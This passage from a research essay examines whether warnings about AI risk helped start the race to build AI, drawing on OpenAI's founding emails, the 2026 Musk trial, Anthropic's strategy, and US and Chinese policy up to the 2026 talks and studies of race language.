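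There is much more evidence that Musk feared DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind" as a contrast, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of a Verge article, reports Brockman's testimony that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and had asked at a dinner whether Hassabis was evil.

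The fear continued after OpenAI opened. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and worked for Musk, wrote to him that there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could meaningfully do so.

Most of these messages are about who would control AI, and few are about whether it can be controlled at all. Fear that the wrong people will control AI is easier to turn into a reason for building it first than fear that nobody can control it. Altman's email combined the two concerns. He wanted Google to lose the race, and he seems to have assumed that a lab with better intentions could make the technology safe.

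### From safety project to competitor

OpenAI's founders continued to hear warnings after the announcement. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, and the warning led them to discuss secrecy but not whether to build the technology.

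The safety mission was useful in hiring too. In December 2015, when DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, Altman told Musk that the recruits were joking about DeepMind not having "do the right thing" on its side. In January 2018, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". The founders therefore had a practical reason to keep talking about the danger while they competed. They could still have been sincere, and an appeal to safety can attract researchers because the people making it believe it.

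In emails from 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk, Sutskever listed what the laboratory would need to build safe AGI: the best AI results every year, an expansion from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Less than a week later, Musk urged American state governors to regulate AI. Gregory cites the two events in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* as evidence that the people most worried about safety were the ones accelerating AI development. Musk may have seen no contradiction, since regulation would also have applied to Google.

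The same month, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He thought China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company with its own hardware in 2018 and a government project at an unspecified date. News of a foreign competitor prompted this exchange, rather than a new warning about the dangers of AI, so it is evidence for race dynamics but weaker evidence that talk of risk started them. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish, and it wanted to show that Musk had supported a for-profit company.

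The founders then used their argument about Google against each other. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the company structure he wanted could make him a dictator. Musk ended the discussions within minutes.

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company, Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might make things worse by giving Google its advances for free. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla so that it could afford to compete, and Musk agreed. Neither man concluded that OpenAI should publish less or stop. Musk left OpenAI's board the following month.

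### The trial of 2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying a charity he had funded with $38 million. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he himself had wanted a for-profit company and was trying to hurt a competitor. When the case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, each side had a strong reason to claim that it cared about humanity and that the other wanted control.

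*Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk testified he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which he said had all the money, computers and talent. He also said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that the lawyer implied during cross-examination that Musk's worries sharpened whenever someone else was in charge.

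At a staff meeting in February 2018, Musk explained why he was leaving OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, a researcher there, later testified that Musk seemed to want to build AGI very fast because he feared what someone else would do with it. Achiam told him in front of the staff that this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's colleagues later gave him a golden trophy shaped like a donkey, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic, presented it to him.

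Brockman, recalling the same meeting, said Musk told the staff that he would not work on safety and that catching up mattered most, because there was no purpose in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. If that account is accurate, Musk put speed ahead of safety because he feared his rivals. Achiam and his colleagues had the same fears about AI but concluded that safety should come before speed.

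Both witnesses had reasons to make Musk look reckless. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, and Musk's lawyers put Brockman's at about $30 billion. The lawyers also read out entries from Brockman's 2017 journal in which he wrote that getting away from Musk could bring him $1 billion. The trophy at least supports the claim that there was an argument about safety.

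Altman testified that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. He said Musk had at one point suggested taking 90% of a for-profit company's shares. When the founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk supposedly answered that control might pass to his children. Musk acknowledged that for-profit AI companies, including his own company, xAI, created a safety risk.

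The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, warned that the struggle to win the race was a threat to humanity. He also told the court that whichever company reached AGI first would have a very big advantage. A competitor could take that advantage as a reason to hurry.

On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They also did not decide whether Musk had acted improperly by recruiting OpenAI's staff for a rival effort, as OpenAI argued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal. The judge had also told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety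 risks of AI, so nobody systematically tested the witnesses' accounts of why they had built AI.

### Whether OpenAI would have existed anyway

Musk's support seems to have depended on his fear of AI. He expressed that fear in public before OpenAI existed and in private for years afterwards, and nobody has produced evidence that he planned an AI laboratory for other reasons before 2015. Without his money and reputation, the founders would have found it harder to hire researchers away from Google. So talk of risk probably helped create OpenAI in the form it took in 2015.

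It is less clear that talk of risk caused the wider race. Google and Facebook were already paying AI researchers very high salaries. Facebook had opened its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in his deposition that the company watched DeepMind because its methods promised breakthroughs in fields such as translation. These companies had ordinary commercial reasons to build more powerful AI, and one of them might have backed a laboratory like OpenAI a few years later even without talk of risk.

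Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* gives OpenAI's founders more responsibility. According to Wink's summary of the book, Altman argued that Google or China would build superintelligence if OpenAI didn't, but no other organisation could have started the race when OpenAI did. If so, the founders helped make their prediction come true by acting on it. But the prediction was reasonable in 2015, because Google already had far more computing power and its own research group as well as DeepMind. OpenAI's main effect may have been on timing, because ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed Google and others to release products sooner.

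The charge that safety was only an excuse fits some of the founders' later behaviour better than the early record. In 2015 they chose a structure that limited what they could earn, and they discussed the dangers in private. By 2017 they were fighting over shares and control. Still, someone with an ambition to be the person who saves the world from AI would have written much the same emails as someone who sincerely feared it.

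The discussions that led to OpenAI also led to safety research. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned general worries about accidents into problems that engineers could study. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later made ChatGPT easier to use. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety.

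### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

DeepMind's founders met their first major backer through people who worried about AI. In 2010 Hassabis and Shane Legg attended the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, an annual conference about superhuman AI and other future technologies. The organiser was the Singularity Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that studied how to make such AI safe. The speakers included both enthusiasts and people who gave warnings.

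Peter Thiel, an investor who funded the institute, gave a party at his house. Hassabis has recalled that he had read Thiel played chess, so instead of pitching his company at the party, he talked to him about why the game was interesting. This won him a proper meeting, and Thiel's firm later invested in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded work on AI risk, invested too, as did Musk, who told CNBC in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI because it might turn out to be dangerous.

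Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build general AI when they came to the summit looking for money, so no warning there gave them the idea. Hassabis had worked on AI for video games before studying neuroscience, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He built the technology despite this worry, but nothing suggests that the danger was what attracted him.

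The summit provided an introduction to investors who took general AI seriously when few others did. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", because he had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is in a position to know about OpenAI, and he wrote this a year before Musk's lawsuit. But Yudkowsky was one of his harshest critics, so Altman may also have meant this as a taunt.

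When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of its technology. Talk of risk probably influenced these conditions and DeepMind's funding, but the plan to build AI came from the founders' scientific ambition.

### xAI and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, along with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

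Musk started xAI before he called for a pause, although the usual account reverses the order. Nevada business records show that he incorporated the company on 9 March, about two weeks before the pause letter came out. In an email of 15 May, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces from another lawsuit, he wrote that purchases of AI chips were necessary and that xAI would be responsible for paying for them. He was therefore preparing to compete during the months when he had asked others to stop.

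Musk's founding of xAI did not strictly break the letter's terms. The new company had no system close to GPT-4, and the first version of its chatbot, released that November, scored below GPT-4 on xAI's own tests. But a pause by the leaders would have given xAI time to catch up, so Musk's signature is poor evidence of caution.

When Musk launched xAI, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He wanted the company to build a system as curious and truthful as possible, and argued that such a system would find humanity too interesting to destroy. His reasoning was close to Altman's in 2015. But by 2023 Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI, left it and told its leaders that they would fail. He had wanted to build AI since before the letter, so the letter can't have caused that wish. Rivalry with OpenAI explains the timing at least as well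 as fear does. The judge in Oakland similarly observed that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

Other people who signed the letter became more careful. Bengio turned his work towards AI safety and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI without dangerous goals of its own.

### Anthropic and the argument for staying at the frontier

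Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, including work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. Worries about safety thus helped lead people who were already building powerful AI to start another AI company.

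Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in AI close to human ability, so researchers would need access to such systems to study them. It has since described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. Altman had made nearly the same argument to Musk for building a laboratory outside Google.

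Anthropic at first showed some restraint. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude only in March 2023, when it thought the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. The company probably gave up money and fame by waiting, which counts against the idea that its concern about AI risk was merely an excuse.

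TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had predicted in its fundraising documents that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company that believes this has a strong reason to race, and so do its competitors if they read the documents.

Anthropic also argues that a careful company at the frontier can lead others to copy its precautions. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more powerful models to stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. They may have followed Anthropic's example, but the British government had also asked companies to set out their safety policies before its summit that November.

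In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It reasoned that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A critic might say the company abandoned a promise when it became hard to keep, but the decision also follows from what Anthropic had said since 2023 about the value of staying at the frontier, so it is weak evidence about how sincere the founders were.

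Anthropic has not persuaded everyone who shares its fears. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce AI risks, organised a public statement against the company.

Anthropic's founders would probably have worked on frontier AI somewhere even if they had been less afraid of it. By leaving OpenAI, they added another strong competitor, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a competitor usually raises the risk of disaster. They also built large teams to study how AI systems work inside and how to train them to behave well, and published much of what they found. Some of that research would have happened at OpenAI if they had stayed, though perhaps with fewer people and less money.

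## Case histories from governments

Governments publish more about their decisions than companies do, but most of what they publish defends decisions they have already made. Officials who write a national AI plan give public reasons for it but seldom record which briefing or essay persuaded them, and their private papers may take decades to reach historians. The clearest case of a warning that helped start a government programme is therefore an old one.

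### The 1939 letter

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw that this might make a bomb possible and feared that Germany would build one first. In the summer of 1939 he and Albert Einstein drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Einstein signed because his name would carry more weight.

Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, though far from certain. He pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. He asked the government to stay in touch with physicists and help them find money. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter in October. Roosevelt told an aide, "This requires action", and a new Advisory Committee on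 Uranium met ten days later.

The letter almost certainly led to the committee, but whether it led to the bomb is less clear. The committee began with $6,000 for materials and made slow progress for nearly two years. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war, and their report did more than the letter to persuade Washington to commit to building one. The army took over in 1942, when the United States was already fighting. The British report would probably have reached Roosevelt even if Einstein had never written to him.

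The German government heard a similar message in April 1939, when the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the War Office that nuclear physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any existing one, and that the first country to use it would have an enormous advantage. Germany started its own project, but by 1942 its army no longer expected a bomb in time for the war. The Americans learned this only in late 1944, when their own project was well advanced. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left because the original reason for the project had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

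Einstein and Szilard wrote to Roosevelt in 1939 because they wanted the government to work on the bomb, and he responded much as they had hoped. People who warn that AI might escape human control usually hope for restraint, so the letter can't show how often their kind of warning backfires. It does show that fear of a rival's programme can start a project that continues after the fear turns out to be mistaken.

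### China's 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and its core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

The Obama White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, one on general policy and one on research, and a third in December on the economy. Elsa Kania, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security who helped translate the Chinese plan, said the American plans and policies of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy, according to *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent* (Metz, 2018). Metz also found the Chinese plan remarkably similar to the American reports.

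The American and Chinese plans have much in common, but this doesn't prove much, because most governments writing an AI plan would probably come up with a similar list. In their October research plan, American officials recommended long-term investment in basic research, better ways for people and AI to work together, attention to ethics and law, safe and secure systems, shared data, technical standards and a larger workforce. The Chinese plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives in English, has a counterpart to nearly all of these.

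The State Council's own explanation is better evidence for Kania's view. The council wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy and introducing more plans for it, and that China had to seize the initiative. It also gave domestic reasons, including slower economic growth, an ageing population and the hope that AI would help maintain "social stability".

AlphaGo, an AI system built by Google's DeepMind, may also have mattered. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016, and China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in May 2017. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* reported that the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat. According to Quartz, two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role in the plan. *U.S.-China Competition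 in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report to Congress, says Chinese commentators call Ke Jie's defeat a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have started the plan. The State Council completed the text on 8 July, six weeks after the match, and the government already had a three-year AI programme. In February 2017 its economic planning agency had agreed to fund a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu. The match might have made the final text more ambitious. Lee Sedol's defeat, more than a year earlier, had much more time to influence officials. They could have learned from it what AI could do, and then from the White House reports that the American government was taking AI seriously.

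Neither influence is good evidence about the effects of talking about risk. AlphaGo demonstrated a capability and included no warning. The White House reports were mostly about opportunity. The October policy report discussed superintelligent AI, but concluded that these long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. If Kania is right, one government's published interest in AI helped prompt another's, which might have happened even if the Americans had never mentioned a danger.

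Some American caution about AI may have reached China too. The State Council devoted a paragraph of its plan to problems AI might cause, such as lost jobs, invasions of privacy and trouble in international relations. It aimed to have initial AI laws, ethical norms and a way of assessing AI security by 2025. Between 2021 and 2023, China issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, though partly to control political content.

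### The National Security Commission and the chip controls

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. In the commission's *Final Report*, its executive director described its mission from Congress as maintaining the US advantage in AI. The commission therefore had the goal of staying ahead before its members heard any warnings from witnesses.

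The commissioners finished in 2021. They wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, and the government to fund more research and tighten controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. As a precaution, they also recommended that the United States state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask China and Russia to promise the same.

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or much of the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing a WIRED report, traces the key work on these controls to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then served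 on the National Security Commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House advisers on technology.

These careers make it plausible that worries about very powerful AI influenced the controls, but they are weak evidence of anyone's motives. Matheny had also run a research agency for the American intelligence services, where he had ordinary reasons to think about China. He left the White House in July 2022, three months before the controls came out. The Commerce Department justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. In September 2022, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States needed as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

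The first Trump administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. The US government would therefore probably have tightened its chip controls without help from people worried about human extinction, though they may have turned its attention to the chips that train AI.

Export controls are also an awkward example of enthusiasm for building AI, because they slow a rival without speeding up development at home. Someone who fears AI might support them to gain time for safety work. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, but more enmity offsets this. If controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk of disaster would stay at 60%.

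There is some evidence for both effects. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that Chinese developers struggle to get enough computing power, and that export controls have helped push China's own chip industry to develop faster. In May 2024, the third phase of a state-backed Chinese chip fund raised $47.5 billion.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, important members of the Biden administration became more worried about AGI, according to Transformer. Ideas spread in Washington that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Some of the think tanks that shaped official thinking had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is concerned with global catastrophes and also funds Transformer. If this account is right, people who worried about catastrophe helped give officials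 a reason to race. But Transformer quotes no official who gave AGI as the reason for a particular decision.

The same administration also acted on the risks directly. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain and found plenty more to worry about. This looks like one of Bostrom's evocation hazards, except that the vivid story encouraged regulation. The White House had already been working on AI safety for months, so the film can't have been a major cause. A year later, Biden issued a national security memorandum telling agencies to keep the United States ahead in AI and to test advanced models for dangers such as help with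 biological weapons.

### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing for an American lead in AI. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI much more intelligent than people, until the company fired him that April. Safety researchers use "situational awareness" to mean an AI system's awareness of its own circumstances, which they consider a danger. Goldman (2025) explains in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy ...* that Aschenbrenner instead used it to mean governments' and investors' understanding of how soon AGI might arrive and what would happen if the United States fell behind.

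Aschenbrenner thought that AGI was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence would follow, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. He also wrote that nobody yet knew how to control such a system and that AI companies were doing far too little to protect their secrets from spies. He expected the American government to end up running AGI development. In *The Project*, the chapter about this, he retold the story of Szilard, whose alarm other people dismissed until experimental results convinced most scientists that a bomb was close. He expected scientists, executives and officials to reach a similar consensus about AGI.

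Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed Aschenbrenner's essay around, and that President Trump's daughter Ivanka praised it on social media. When Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, read the essay, he thought some general would say "This requires action", the words Roosevelt had used in 1939. Wide circulation doesn't show that the essay changed anyone's policy, and Goldman names no official who acted on it.

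Many safety researchers felt betrayed. They had argued for caution and regulation, and they thought Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments into a sales pitch to investors. He had started a hedge fund around the time he published the essay, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. One former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much work on AI risk, complained that his talk of a race to AGI was becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Other safety researchers agreed with most of his predictions and were glad that more people were hearing them.

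Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that leaders who think a struggle for survival will be over in a few years can justify almost anything to win it, while another decade would give them time for safety research and for building trust between countries. Some of his technical reasons for doubting Aschenbrenner's dates, such as that language models could not reason, have not held up well. His point about urgency doesn't depend on them, because someone who thinks AGI is three years away will find a slow precaution hard to accept whether or not the date is right.

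*Situational Awareness* called for the United States to compete, so it is not a simple example of a warning that backfired. An official who read it and asked for a national AGI project would have understood it correctly. The safety researchers' complaint suggests a less direct side effect, in which they persuade one reader that AI will be extremely powerful, and he then persuades many others that their country must have it first.

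### The call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a project very like the one Aschenbrenner had predicted. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders first. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

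The commissioners had time to read Aschenbrenner's essay, since he published it on 4 June and their report is current to 11 October. Both documents used the Manhattan Project as a model. Aschenbrenner thought the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, while the commissioners wrote more generally that a lead in key technologies would tip the balance of power.

But the recommendation has other possible sources. The chapter behind it drew on a hearing the commission held on 1 February 2024, four months before the essay. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he proposed the idea to his colleagues. The hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), does not list him as a commissioner, so he probably joined later. He could have made the proposal before or after the essay came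 out.

Kuiken told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. He had urged the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. At a hearing about the report, he said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage", according to The Washington Times (2024). He did not mention the essay in either explanation, and neither did the commissioners in the text of their recommendation.

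The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also much older than the essay. Altman had used it in his 2015 email to Musk. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the government would have to give OpenAI billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, credits the essay with making the idea mainstream but notes that people had discussed it for years.

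The public documents therefore do not establish that *Situational Awareness* influenced the commission. It may well have, because officials shared it widely, and it may have made an existing idea sound more respectable. A memo citing the essay would be evidence that it played a decisive role, and a draft of the recommendation from before June 2024 would be evidence against this.

Aschenbrenner wanted strict security and a serious effort to solve the problem of control. The commissioners asked for money, contracts and supplies, and attached no safety conditions. When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he said that there were definitely risks along the way and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". If the commissioners had read Aschenbrenner's essay, the difference between the two proposals would fit Guest and colleagues' concern that listeners absorb the claim that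 AI is powerful but neglect the warning that it is dangerous. The difference would be just as easy to explain if the commissioners had never read the essay and simply wanted to beat China.

The commission's evidence of a Chinese race to AGI was thin. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). But the commission's chapter on technology deals mainly with chips, cloud computing and the industrial and military uses of AI, and mentions AGI in its recommendations. Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has not concentrated its computing power as a state project would require. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do want to build AGI. Einstein also misjudged a rival when he warned Roosevelt about a German bomb, but he could cite Germany's halt on uranium sales from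 Czechoslovak mines.

### Racing without a belief in AGI

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, cited R1 as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke the order, which Sacks said had held American companies back.

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan proposes removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging states from regulating AI, and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

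Several of the same officials did not believe that AGI was close. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which means American chips, software and models. Someone can want to win this race for customers without believing that AI will ever be smarter than people.

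So a government can race to build AI without fearing superhuman AI or even expecting it. Commercial and military rivalry can be enough, particularly when companies lobby for the same policies. The case doesn't rule out that earlier warnings mattered, because Trump's officials took over a government that already talked about a race, and some of that talk came from people who did expect AGI. But US officials had begun to worry about China's AI in 2017, well before most of them had heard of AGI.

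Believing in AGI may affect how a government races more than whether it races. Biden's officials tried to keep advanced chips from China, while Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Officials who don't expect the race to have a decisive finish have less reason to treat a rival's progress as an emergency, but they also have less reason to keep safety rules. Rendall and colleagues made a similar argument about policymakers who dismiss superintelligence.

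As precautions, the Action Plan also recommends researching how AI systems work inside and how to control them, testing advanced models for national security risks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can use them to make a pathogen. Government concern about AI risk therefore survived the change of president, though in a smaller role.

Race language may itself do harm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that some of the harm people blame on warnings about AI could come from open talk of dominance.

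### The official talks of 2026

American and Chinese leaders have also used the risks of AI as a reason to meet. In late 2023 they agreed to pursue limited cooperation on several subjects, including AI. Officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, three days before the congressional commission called for its Manhattan Project, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission had recommended seeking such a promise in 2021, and other bodies had recommended it too.

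Official contact resumed under Trump, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a central figure. Bessent does not clearly belong to either side. Transformer reports that the two governments were considering talks led by him at about the time he wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

In September 2026 the two governments announced the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and the channel for AI incidents. The channel is the strongest sign that danger gave them a reason to cooperate. It would be of little use to countries that cared only about who was ahead, because it helps only if both sides think that an AI accident or attack could hurt them, or that one side might mistake an accident for an attack.

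Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), that agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

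The governments' written commitments are therefore modest. They announced a dialogue and an incident channel in September, and China published a general principle in November. The evidence for the most specific promise, about military decisions, is Bessent's account of a private conversation. The nuclear statement from Lima was narrower, but both governments recorded it.

Shared risk was probably not the only reason for the talks. The two presidents had trade and other disputes to discuss, and would have met even if AI had not been on the agenda. Each government may also have hoped to learn how advanced the other's AI was. In September, Trump was reluctant to accept further guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, which suggests that he saw no conflict between talking about the danger and continuing to race. The talks are good evidence that risk can get rivals to talk. Evidence of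 restraint would have to come from later actions, such as one government reporting an accident through the new channel or delaying a system because of something it had agreed.

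## Studies of public language and of the AI summits

Officials and executives leave a much larger record of what they say in public than of why they act. Several researchers have searched their public statements for talk of an AI race.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was among the first papers to treat talk of an AI race as a danger in itself. The two University of Cambridge researchers wrote it in November 2017, four months after China published its plan to lead the world in AI. They considered the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of an actual race between companies or states. In an actual race, competitors might cut corners on safety or come into conflict. Talk of a race can do harm before one begins, because anyone who believes that others are racing has a reason to start.

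Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the talk of a race had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small number of talented researchers and governments were announcing large ambitions. They suggested that researchers look for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI, ones that would encourage cooperation. Their paper is a short conceptual argument that gives reasons to worry about race language but doesn't measure how common it is or what effects it has.

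### Race language in the news

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the think tank where some of the people behind the chip controls had worked, published a study of this language called *Mainframes*. Researchers looked for descriptions of AI as a contest in more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. They noted whether each writer or speaker wanted to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise the idea of a race. Most wanted to explain the world. In the United States, the people who used race language to motivate a change came mainly from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

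*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. About 125,600 of the articles mentioned AI. The researchers counted how often these framed AI in terms of competition, killer robots, mass unemployment or an economic gold rush. The competition frame appeared 1,702 times, more than twice as often as any other. But fewer than 3% of the articles about AI used any of the four frames, and many reported only on companies' business.

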